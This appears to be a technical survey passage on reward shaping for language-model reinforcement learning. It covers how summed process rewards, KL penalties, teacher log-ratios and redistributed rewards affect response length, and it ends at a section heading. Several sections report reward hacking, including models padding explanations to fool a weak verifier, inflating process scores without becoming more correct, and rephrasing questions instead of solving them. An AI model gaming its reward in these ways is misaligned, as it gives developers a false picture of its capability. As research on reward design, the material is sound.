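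Dividing by a fixed number instead of the actual number of steps restores the bonus for each step. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) scores each action of an idea-generating agent from −1 to 1, counts each unused action as −1, and divides by the maximum number of actions, $N_{\max}$. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{N_{\max}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i + 1)\; -\; 1$$

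Any action that scores above −1 therefore raises the total, up to the maximum. This was meant to discourage very short runs, but it also rewards taking a poor action over taking none.

Multiplying the scores instead favors shorter responses. At 0.98 per step, the product is 0.92 after 4 steps, 0.82 after 10 and 0.55 after 30. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests rewarding each step with the logarithm of its probability of being correct. The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the product, and every uncertain step lowers it because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative.

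Multiplying step scores gives no reward for extra steps, but a model can still exploit the product. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the product alone. The process reward rose quickly while correctness hardly changed. The model scored 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% for training on outcomes. A 7B model trained the same way lost less than one point. Bounding the total removes the incentive to keep adding steps, but a model can still raise its reward by writing in a style the scorer overrates.

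*SCOPE-RL* (2026) tries to avoid both problems by scoring more than correctness. It multiplies a score for useful steps by a penalty factor for each kind of undesirable step, including redundant ones, and by a factor that falls slowly as the number of steps grows. This penalises redundancy directly, but it also explicitly favours fewer steps even when all of them are useful.

### When longer steps score higher

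Length effects can come from the scores themselves as well as from how a developer combines them. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened reasoning steps, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite them in more words with the same meaning. The same process reward model consistently gave the longer versions higher scores.

They correct the score by training a second model to estimate how much of it comes from length and style, removing that part, and subtracting a small penalty per token. They tested this by sampling 16 solutions per problem from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and using the scorer to pick one. Average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the chosen solutions were about 41% shorter. The token penalty alone shortened them by about 10% and barely changed accuracy.

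The test ranked each solution by its lowest step score, which extra steps cannot raise, so the preference for long solutions must have come from the scores themselves. A smaller reinforcement-learning test with GRPO also gave higher accuracy and shorter responses after the correction.

Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the other. If every step scored 0.9 whatever its length, the scorer would have no length bias, but the sum would still grow with the number of steps. Taking the minimum step score instead of the sum stops that growth, but a biased scorer still rewards wordy steps.

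The two faults can also have opposite effects, since adding up step scores encourages a model to split a solution into many steps, while a preference for long steps encourages it to merge them. A developer who tracks only the number of steps, or only the number of tokens, could miss either effect.

### Bonuses for reasoning words and lines

Some developers count signs of reasoning instead of using a process reward model. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then added one of two bonuses. The first was the response's length as a share of the maximum length. The second was 0.05 for each use of "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively", up to 20 uses in total.

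Both the length bonus and the word bonus made responses longer. Only the length bonus lowered accuracy, because more responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

With either bonus, every correct response earns at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0. The length bonus hurt accuracy anyway, because a model that learns to write more may not finish in time. The word bonus stops growing after 20 words, which may explain why it did less harm. It still doubles the reward for a correct answer that contains enough of these words, whether or not the model verifies anything.

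A threshold bonus gives even less reason to pad. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a bonus of 3 for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, the trained model wrote about six lines on average, and lines containing arithmetic were more common in correct responses than in wrong ones. The paper takes this as evidence against simple padding. This reward should not encourage padding beyond three lines, because a fourth line adds nothing to it.

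### Whether better verifiers remove the problem

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied a task with a perfect verifier. A model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action, citing the facts that mattered. The policies were small enough for a program to find every minimal set of facts that determines a decision, so the researchers could score each explanation exactly.

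Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the exact score raised its average from 0.731 to 0.871 on policies it had not seen in training. The same model was then trained with a weaker verifier that checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient. Its score under that verifier was 0.940, but its true score fell to 0.667. One of the model's explanations cited eight facts when three were enough to settle the decision. Word counts stayed ordinary, so monitoring response length would not have revealed the padding.

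This is good evidence that a better verifier can prevent padding, but accuracy was not the only improvement. The exact score goes down when a model cites irrelevant facts, and it is a single bounded score for the whole explanation. If a developer adds up the scores from a perfect judge of whether each *step* is correct, the total has neither property.

Penalising irrelevant material does not necessarily prevent repetition either. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching human ones. When the reward measured only how many of the human points were covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A reward that also measured precision worked for longer, but the model eventually repeated identical critiques. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the grader to check for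 repeated arguments first.

Changing what the scorer measures is another option. A score for progress towards the answer, for example, would give a redundant step roughly zero.

### The case for process rewards

Process rewards can speed up learning. With the minimum rule, Cheng and colleagues matched the accuracy of outcome-only training on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. The gains in final accuracy are often smaller. Gao and colleagues trained six models with Clip and Delta together, and sampled accuracy on MATH was 0.4 to 1.8 points higher than with outcome rewards alone.

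Process scores are most useful when every sampled answer is wrong, because the outcome rewards are then all equal and give GRPO no training signal. Agrawal and colleagues report that this happened on 46% of MATH prompts for their 1.5B model before training, and on 83% of prompts in a harder set. Their method, VeriGate, uses process scores only for those prompts and trains on outcomes for the rest. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the 1.5B model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the 7B model. More than two-thirds of the 1.5B model's gain came from one small benchmark.

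Restricting process scores in this way limits the damage they can do, but VeriGate still adds them up. It credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group. Suppose two failed responses have 4 and 10 steps, and every step scores 0.5. The sums run from 2.0 down to 0.5 in the short response and from 5.0 down to 0.5 in the long one, with an overall average of 2.32. Every step of the short response is below that average, while the first six steps of the long response are above it. Training would favour the longer failure even though its steps are no better.

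Agrawal and colleagues prove that their advantages do not change if all these sums shift by the same amount. An extra step does not shift all the sums equally, because it raises only the sums of earlier steps in its own response.

Outcome rewards alone can also distort response length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shrank responses almost to zero length as the model learned to answer without reasoning. Adding a process reward based on written criteria reversed this, but without a length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. With both the process reward and the penalty, length stayed within a narrow range.

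## Per-token penalties and rewards based on log-probabilities

Some dense rewards are computed from the probabilities that language models assign to tokens, so they don't require a process reward model trained to judge reasoning. The most common of these rewards is a penalty.

A policy trained on a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. To limit this, developers penalise it for departing from a *reference model*, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual set-up, the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response, while each token receives

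$$-\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives token $y_t$ after the text $s_t$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)$ is the reference model's probability for the same token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

### What the penalties add up to

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up to the log-ratio of the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

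$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A single token can earn a bonus instead of a penalty. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gave it 0.4, the token earns $0.69\beta$. But the average total penalty over the policy's own responses is $\beta$ times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two models, which cannot be negative. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which is at most $\log 1 = 0$.

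The same argument applies to each additional token, so writing more never lowers the expected total penalty and usually raises it. Suppose the log-ratio averages 0.01 per token and $\beta$ is 0.001. A 500-token response then loses 0.005 and a 10,000-token response loses 0.1, which equals B's advantage over A in the running example.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes the effective strength of a summed penalty as $\beta$ times the length, notes that this can favour short outputs, and recommends the mean per token instead. However, a policy can lower the mean by adding text on which the two models agree.

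The total does not have to grow in proportion to length. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that the KL divergence of their trained models fell rapidly with length, which fits earlier evidence that such training mostly changes the first tokens of a response.

The penalty's effect on the decision to continue also depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates the sum into terms for the tokens of each solution attempt and terms for the single-token decisions to stop or try again. A decision token's own penalty is one term among perhaps hundreds. But if the algorithm credits each token with all later rewards, the credit for a decision to try again also includes the penalties for the whole next attempt.

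The KL penalty is part of the base objective, which becomes the outcome reward minus the penalty. It is not potential-based shaping, because its total differs between complete responses. It also depends on the policy, so it is not a fixed reward.

### The reference model's lengths carry over

Let $R(y)$ be the outcome reward. The regularised objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

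To find its optimum, multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and divide by the sum $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Solving this for $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substituting it into the objective cancels $R(y)$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

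The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Under the optimal policy, two responses with the same outcome reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. If the reference model is twice as likely to write a padded correct answer as a concise one, the optimal policy is too. With an unregularised outcome reward, both answers would score the same.

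Average length can still change. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly 30% of the time, and its correct answers average 7,000 tokens while its wrong answers average 14,000. Its overall average is 11,900. With rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy is correct 76% of the time and averages 8,680 tokens. The average falls because more of the answers are correct, not because correct answers get shorter.

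This seems to conflict with the finding that a summed penalty favours short outputs. But at the optimum,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = R(y) - \beta\log Z(x)$$

so two correct responses pay exactly the same total penalty, even if one has 50 tokens and the other 5,000. The extra cost of length comes from departures that earn no reward. Those are common in practice, because every update changes weights that the model uses for all its text.

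### Shaping still works under the penalty

Undiscounted potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero adds $-\Phi(x)$ to the total reward of every response. This multiplies every term in the formula for $\pi^*$ by $e^{-\Phi(x)/\beta}$. The same factor appears in the sum $Z(x)$ and cancels, so the optimal policy stays the same.

Li and colleagues derive this result token by token. Their algebra contains a small error, but the result is correct. In a regularised task, the value of a state is $V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, and the optimal probability of an action depends only on $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Shaping lowers both $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so their difference and the optimal probabilities stay the same.

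With the penalty, as with an entropy term, any difference between responses' bonus totals changes the optimal policy. Without either term, and with a known base reward, the totals can differ somewhat without changing it. If one response's total exceeds another's by $\Delta$, the bonus multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second's by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.01$, a bonus of 0.001 per token multiplies the probability of a version with 100 extra tokens, relative to the original, by about 22,000.

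### A log-ratio as a reward

The formula for the optimum also works in reverse. Given an optimal policy and its reference model, the log-ratio reveals the reward. Rafailov and colleagues showed that this holds for each token:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

Here $r$ is the true token reward, $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$, and $V^*(s)$ is the best regularised return still available from $s$. The value of an action is $Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s) + V^*(s')$, and the optimal policy satisfies $\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the result.

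The log-ratio is therefore the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. The result assumes that:

- each token leads to exactly one next state and there is no discounting;
- finished responses have a value of zero;
- $\pi^*$ is exactly optimal for this reward, reference model and $\beta$.

Two responses can also be compared only if they share a prompt, because the total is $R(y) - V^*(x)$ and $V^*(x)$ cancels only when the prompts match. Adding an exact log-ratio to the outcome reward would give $2R(y) - V^*(x)$. This leaves the unregularised optimum unchanged, but with a KL penalty it is equivalent to halving $\beta$.

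The last assumption matters most because *any* language model is optimal for some reward, namely its own log-ratio, so the identity cannot show that a given model has learned the intended one. Rafailov and colleagues examined a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. When they put a wrong salary and job title into a summary of a Reddit post, the model's log-ratios picked out the wrong words. This result is encouraging, but it is only one illustrated example.

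Beam search keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones. For a DPO model, this amounts to searching for a high learned reward. In their experiment, five beams raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, but with more beams the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell.

A length penalty during training doesn't fully remove the log-ratio reward's dependence on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that such a penalty shortened the outputs of DPO-like methods, but length still explained 19 to 37% of the variance in the reward in 11 of 12 penalised settings.

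### Adding an imperfect log-ratio to an outcome reward

PRIME, a method from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, adds log-ratios to a correctness reward. A scorer model $\pi_\phi$ learns from whole responses labelled correct or wrong. Its score for a response is

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and training adjusts the scorer so that the logistic function of this score predicts correctness. The same log-ratio for a single token then serves as that token's reward, so nobody has to label individual steps.

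The method rests on a result that Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. The running total after $t$ tokens equals

$$q_t = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\;\middle|\;\text{first } t \text{ tokens}\right]$$

This is a kind of average of the final score over the ways the reference model might finish the response. It lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. Yuan and colleagues describe it as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but that reward is the scorer's own $r_\phi$, which may differ from true correctness.

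In potential-based shaping terms, $q_t$ is a potential that starts at zero and ends at $r_\phi(y)$, which is not zero, so PRIME's addition changes the objective. The total is still much safer than a sum of positive step scores. It is a single learned score for the whole response, spread over the tokens, and a redundant token adds to it only if the scorer assigns that token a higher probability than the reference model does.

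Small errors can still add up. Cui and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. If the scorer gives each token of a certain kind of padding a probability 2% higher than the reference model does, each token earns about 0.001, and 1,000 tokens earn about as much as a correct answer worth 1. Continuing to train the scorer counteracts this, because wrong responses with high scores become counterexamples. Cui and colleagues found these updates essential. When they froze a scorer, it became steadily worse at telling correct responses from wrong ones.

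PRIME's baseline has a separate length effect, like that of the per-step baseline in PURE. PRIME subtracts an average per-token reward, taken from other responses to the same prompt, from every token's reward. This favours short responses when the scorer rates the group highly and long ones when it rates the group poorly.

Compared with outcome rewards alone, PRIME still needed 2.5 times fewer samples in the published experiments and improved results on hard mathematics problems by 6.9%. These gains support PRIME as a new objective that assigns credit more finely.

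### Rewards recovered from demonstrations

Li and colleagues extract a reward from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. They prove that this training is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. With $\beta = 1$ and no reference model, the fine-tuned model satisfies

$$\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

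This suggests using the log-probability itself as a token reward, but it is never positive, so every token lowers the total reward and short responses lose less.

Suppose the demonstrations are full answers, and the fine-tuned model gives a probability of 0.01 to stopping immediately. Take a good answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9:

| Response | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
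| Stop immediately | log 0.01 | −4.6 |
| Good answer, 100 tokens | 100 × log 0.9 | −10.5 |

An empty response gets a higher reward, although the model would write one only 1% of the time. At this rate, any answer longer than 43 tokens gets a lower reward than an empty one.

The identity is correct, but it applies to an objective that also rewards randomness through an entropy term. The optimal policy under that objective is the fine-tuned model itself, which gives empty responses 1% of the time. The entropy term rewards the variety of possible answers, and this exactly offsets the penalty on their tokens. Without it, the optimal policy always gives the single most probable response, which is often short. Li and colleagues trained with a KL weight of only 0.00001, which is far too small to offset the penalty.

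Their toy proof assumes that the end-of-sequence token is at least as probable as any other token. Each extra token then lowers the total, so stopping immediately is best. The example above shows that the problem arises under a much weaker condition, namely that stopping is more probable than one complete continuation.

The remedy is to subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

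$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s) - \log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s)$$

If the checkpoint assigned a probability of 0.02 to stopping immediately and 0.88 to each token of the good answer, the empty response would earn −0.7 and the good answer +2.2.

Li and colleagues write that this cancels the length bias. It removes the automatic penalty on each token, but the totals remain unequal and can now grow with length. Reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model, and for that model's own responses the expected total is a KL divergence, this time with a positive sign, so extra tokens initially add zero or more reward on average. Two hundred tokens like those in the example would receive twice as much reward as one hundred.

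The experiments show that the subtraction matters. With it, all four base models beat their fine-tuned versions on three instruction-following benchmarks, with win rates of 55 to 67%. Removing it lowered win rates by 10 to 20 points and made the result worse than fine-tuning alone in 11 of the 12 comparisons. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, and win rates are only indirect evidence about length. Performance was also best without discounting, as expected if the potentials need $\gamma = 1$ to cancel.

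### Rewards from a teacher

In *on-policy distillation*, the method from the Thinking Machines post, a teacher model grades each token that a student model writes:

$$r_t = \log\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

This is a KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model. *Beyond Teacher Likelihood* (2026) points out that the penalty measures the teacher's preference, not whether the answer is correct. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the penalty may be unreliable because the teacher has to score whatever text the student produces.

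The total reward differs between responses, so the reward is an objective rather than shaping. The student maximizes it by copying the teacher, including the teacher's typical response lengths. Until the student matches the teacher, each additional token has an expected reward of zero or less, which favours stopping. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) accordingly warns that the summed reward has an inherent length bias and high variance. It notes that developers commonly credit each token only with its own reward, as Thinking Machines did.

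That removes the accumulated penalty, but length then depends heavily on how the teacher scores the stop token. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, trained a Qwen3 base model with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher that ends its responses with a different special token. If the student gives its own stop token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives that token 0.001, the reward for stopping is log(0.001/0.8), or −6.7, even if the teacher would also end the response there. The student's probability of using its stop token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero, and many responses ran to the length limit, often continuing long after reaching the right answer.

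Allowing the teacher's token to end a response did not help, because the student almost never wrote it. Adding up the probabilities of all stop tokens and scoring them as one action largely fixed the problem in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models. If the teacher's combined probability of stopping were 0.9, the same decision would earn +0.12. In runs with another model family, responses grew again late in training even though the stop tokens matched, so there must be other causes.

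*Demystifying OPD* (2026) reports the same sudden growth in length, with repetition and truncation. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports all three in two larger models, one of which improved modestly at its tasks while the other got worse. To counter them, *SimpleOPD* leaves special tokens out of the training signal and adds a KL penalty towards the original student.

A teacher can also make responses shorter. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores each token by how much more probability the teacher assigns it when the context calls for light rather than heavy thinking. The objective has no explicit length penalty, but it favours shorter responses.

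When developers combine a teacher with an outcome reward, their relative scale determines which one controls length. In one case from *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), the outcome reward's gradient was about 10,000 times larger than the teacher's. The student no longer learned brevity from the teacher, repeatedly rechecked its answers, and ended with a reward of 0.072. A method that put the two signals on a similar scale and limited the teacher's influence where they conflicted reached 0.822.

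### A privileged copy as the teacher

The teacher can be the same model with extra information. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced ADRS, in which an agent acts without help and a frozen copy of it then rescores the tokens with a written guide to the task in its context. The method subtracts each turn's average log-probability from the log-probability of every token in that turn, then rescales the results. In the standard configuration, the rewards within a turn therefore sum to zero.

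These rewards sum to zero over every response, however many turns or tokens it has, so they do not change the undiscounted objective. The paper states more cautiously that policy invariance would require a fixed potential. A fixed potential is one way to guarantee that every response receives the same total, but here the subtraction does so directly.

The drawback is that GRPO compares only totals, so rewards that add up to zero have no effect on it. ADRS therefore standardises the token rewards and adds them a second time, directly to each token's advantage:

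$$A_t = A_{\text{response}} + \eta Z_t$$

Here $Z_t$ is the standardised token reward and $\eta$ sets its weight. The second addition is not part of the return, so the guarantee does not cover it. It reinforces tokens that are more predictable under the informed copy than the turn's average, whether or not they raise the chance of success. If one of these tokens ends the turn, the update makes ending the turn more likely.

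On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 94.5% success with ADRS and 75.0% with GRPO. On a shopping task with a 7-billion-parameter model, however, ADRS reached 79.7%, while an earlier distillation method reached 82.8%. Since the reward totals are zero, any gain over plain GRPO on the same set-up must come from the term that the invariance argument leaves out.

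## Rewards for progress and redistribution of the final reward

A dense reward leaves the undiscounted objective unchanged if it adds the same total to every response. A simple way to meet this condition is to change only the timing of the existing reward, without adding any. For example, the training program can split a final score of 0.9 into 0.2 for one token, 0.4 for another and 0.3 for a third.

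### Splitting the score by attention

Reward models are usually transformers, which assign an *attention weight* to each token they read. The weight controls how much that token's representation contributes to the next stage of the calculation. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses these weights to split the final score. It takes the weights from the last layer, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescales them so that the weights of the generated tokens add up to 1. If $a_i$ is the weight of token $i$ and $R(y)$ is the score of the response, the token receives

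$$a_i\,R(y)$$

This costs almost nothing, because the reward model calculates the weights anyway.

The paper gives two versions. The first adds these shares to the usual final reward, so the total becomes $2R(y)$. The second distributes a chosen fraction of the reward through the shares and gives the rest at the end, so the total stays $R(y)$. Without a KL penalty, both versions keep the same optimal policies. With a penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, so only the second version leaves the objective unchanged.

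The paper correctly concludes that redistributing the final reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the rewards for each response still add up to $R(y)$. However, the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell doesn't apply in the way its proof assumes. The proof treats the reward given so far as a potential, but this potential ends at $R(y)$ instead of zero, and when the model samples its text, a prefix doesn't determine the final score or the attention weights.

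Splitting the score this way sped up learning in the experiments. When writing positive film reviews, the model reached the best score from ordinary training in fewer than half the steps. In 69% of comparisons on a dialogue task, an automated judge preferred its responses to those of a model trained on the final reward alone.

Much of the benefit may come from spreading the reward over the tokens, regardless of how it is divided. On the dialogue task, the average reward during training was 5.78 with the final reward alone, 6.44 with equal shares for all tokens and 6.55 with attention-based shares. When the researchers forced the film reviews to be longer, training became unstable with the final reward alone but stayed stable even with equal shares.

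### Splitting the score by contribution

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the final score. A phrase that made the response worse still gets a positive reward if the whole response scored well. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

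The members here are segments of the response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. Let $v(S)$ be the reward model's score when only the segments in $S$ are present and blanks replace the others. With $N$ segments, the share of segment $i$ is

$$\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in score from adding segment $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the segments in $S$ come before $i$. The share is therefore the average change in score from adding segment $i$, taken over all orderings.

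A review has two segments, one about disturbing scenes and one about a moving story. The first scores −2 alone, the second scores 5 alone, and together they score 4. The first segment changes the score by −2 if it is added first and by −1 if it is added second, so its share is the average, −1.5. The second changes it by 5 or 6, so its share is 5.5. The shares add up to 4, the score of the whole review.

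Shapley shares always add up to the full score minus the score of an empty response, which Cao and colleagues define as zero. A program has to set that score to zero explicitly. If it instead used the reward model's actual score for a row of blanks, the total would shift by that score, which might depend on the number of blanks.

In their proof, the dense and original rewards give every response the same undiscounted return, so every policy has the same value under both. The result therefore also holds with a KL penalty.

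Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of segments, and the number of subsets doubles with each added segment. Cao and colleagues approximate the values by grouping the segments, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of segments. Even so, 1,000 training steps on a summarisation task took 48 GPU-hours with tokens as segments and 7 with phrases.

The Shapley-trained models scored higher than models trained on the final reward alone on all three tasks, with 9.27 against 6.86 for film reviews, 4.35 against 1.60 for summaries and 7.31 against 6.93 for following instructions. Automated judges found smaller differences, preferring the Shapley-trained model to the one trained on the final reward alone in 61% of comparisons for summaries and 56% for instructions, and to the attention-based one in 60% and 55%. Part of the large gain in summary scores may therefore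 come from text that raises the reward model's score more than it helps readers.

Equal shares scored 6.17 on the instruction task, below the 6.93 for the final reward alone. The attention-based paper found the opposite on similar data, but it averaged rewards over training, whereas Cao and colleagues tested the finished model. Spreading out the reward evidently does not always help by itself. The paper on the redistribution method *RED*, however, reports consistent gains over the final reward alone with three base models.

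These experiments provide little evidence about long reasoning. The film review continuations in *SCAR* were 16 to 24 tokens long, the summaries were fixed at 53 tokens, and the instruction responses were at most 256 tokens. The method also needs a reward model that can score incomplete text. A program that only checks the final answer to a mathematics problem can't usefully score a response with half its sentences blanked out.

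### Why redistribution needs γ = 1

Moving part of a reward to an earlier step leaves the return unchanged only if there is no discounting. The next table compares giving the outcome reward at the end with giving an equal share of it at each step, using the running example with $\gamma = 0.98$.

| Strategy | Steps | Whole reward at the end | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.753 | 0.776 |
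| B | 10 | 0.750 | 0.823 |
| C | 30, mostly padding | 0.390 | 0.530 |

The optimum moves from A to B because early shares are discounted much less than a final reward would be. If the first step received the whole reward, the discount would have no effect. To keep the discount, a developer can multiply the share at step $t$ by $\gamma^{T-t}$, so that each share is worth as much as it would be at the last step. Both papers avoid the problem by using $\gamma = 1$.

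Even then, the guarantee covers the objective and not every training update. As with the Delta rewards of Gao and colleagues, a token can change the rewards before it, but PPO leaves those rewards out when it credits the token. Here the token can change them because every share depends on the finished response. Suppose a reward of 1 is split equally among the tokens. A model that stops at its tenth token earns 0.10 from that token onward. If it writes a filler word there and stops at the eleventh, it earns 2/11, or about 0.18, from the tenth token onward, although the whole response earns 1 in both cases. If the reward is negative, stopping at the tenth token gives the higher value instead. No one has measured how much this matters in training.

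### When the potential ends at the outcome reward

Redistribution divides a score after the response is complete. A *progress reward* measures how much each step changes the chance of success. If a step raises the estimated chance from 0.5 to 0.7, its reward is $0.2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a weight.

These rewards are differences in a potential $\Phi$, the estimated chance of success. Standard shaping sets the final potential to zero. In a progress reward, the natural final value is the outcome itself, because a finished response is either right or wrong. Without discounting, the progress rewards for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ then add up to $\alpha(R(y) - \Phi(x))$, and adding the outcome reward gives

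$$(1+\alpha)\,R(y) - \alpha\,\Phi(x)$$

The total is a positive multiple of the outcome reward minus a term that is constant for a given prompt. It therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the outcome reward, and two correct responses earn the same amount regardless of length. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a prompt potential of 0.5, strategies A, B and C return 0.95, 1.10 and 0.80. B still ranks first, and the gaps between the strategies are 1.5 times as large as under the outcome reward alone.

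This is consistent with the requirement that bonus totals be equal, because that requirement applies to a bonus that must be safe for every base reward. The bonus here is built from one particular base reward and is safe for that one. In Grześ's counterexample, by contrast, the final potentials were unrelated to the rewards of the two goals. A developer who checks a progress reward by comparing bonus totals should therefore expect the totals to differ between correct and incorrect responses, but not between two correct ones.

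The result also holds with discounting if the progress formula uses the objective's discount factor. The final potential then contributes $\alpha\gamma^T R(y)$, which is $\alpha\gamma$ times the discounted outcome reward. With a KL penalty, the larger outcome reward moves the optimal policy further from the reference model.

The final potential has to be the actual outcome reward. If a learned model rates a wrong answer at 0.9 and the program never replaces that estimate with 0, the response keeps an extra $0.9\alpha$. This error can favour convincing wrong answers, but unlike a sum of correctness scores, it doesn't grow with the number of steps.

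### Progress measured with another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward for a reasoning step should measure progress instead of correctness. A model called the *prover* completes the solution many times from each point, and the reward for a step is the prover's success rate after the step minus its success rate before it. They then train a *process advantage verifier* to predict this reward, so that rewarding a step during training doesn't require new completions.

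After the last step, the prover has nothing left to write, so its success rate is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the success rates are exact, the rewards therefore add up to the outcome minus the prover's success rate on the prompt, for any prover.

When Setlur and colleagues instead used the success rate itself as the reward, with strong provers, the trained model only rephrased the question and never solved it. A strong prover succeeds about as often after a rephrasing as before it. If its success rate is 0.9 both before and after, the rephrasing earns 0.9 when the reward is the success rate, but 0 when the reward is the change in that rate.

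The prover's strength matters because its success rate has to differ between good and bad steps. Suppose the model being trained would succeed 20% of the time after one step and 10% after another. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps a correct one if there is one would succeed 59% and 34% of the time, which widens the gap from 10 points to 25. With 32 attempts, it would almost always succeed after either step, and the gap would shrink to about 3 points. A very weak prover would also separate the steps poorly, because it would almost always fail after both.

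Training with these rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7% over training with a learned outcome reward, for models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The 2-billion model reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. It was also the best prover for both models, so a prover doesn't need to be better than the model it helps to train.

However, the equality of totals does not explain these gains or guarantee that progress rewards leave the optimum unchanged. The training update credits each step with its expected outcome plus its own progress, but not the progress of later steps. If it included later progress, the prover's estimates would cancel except for the one at the start of the step, which the step cannot affect. The choice of prover would then change only the noise in the update. Setlur and colleagues instead use each potential difference directly as part of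 a step's advantage, so the prover influences what the model learns and the invariance argument no longer covers the method.

### Progress over long stretches of thinking

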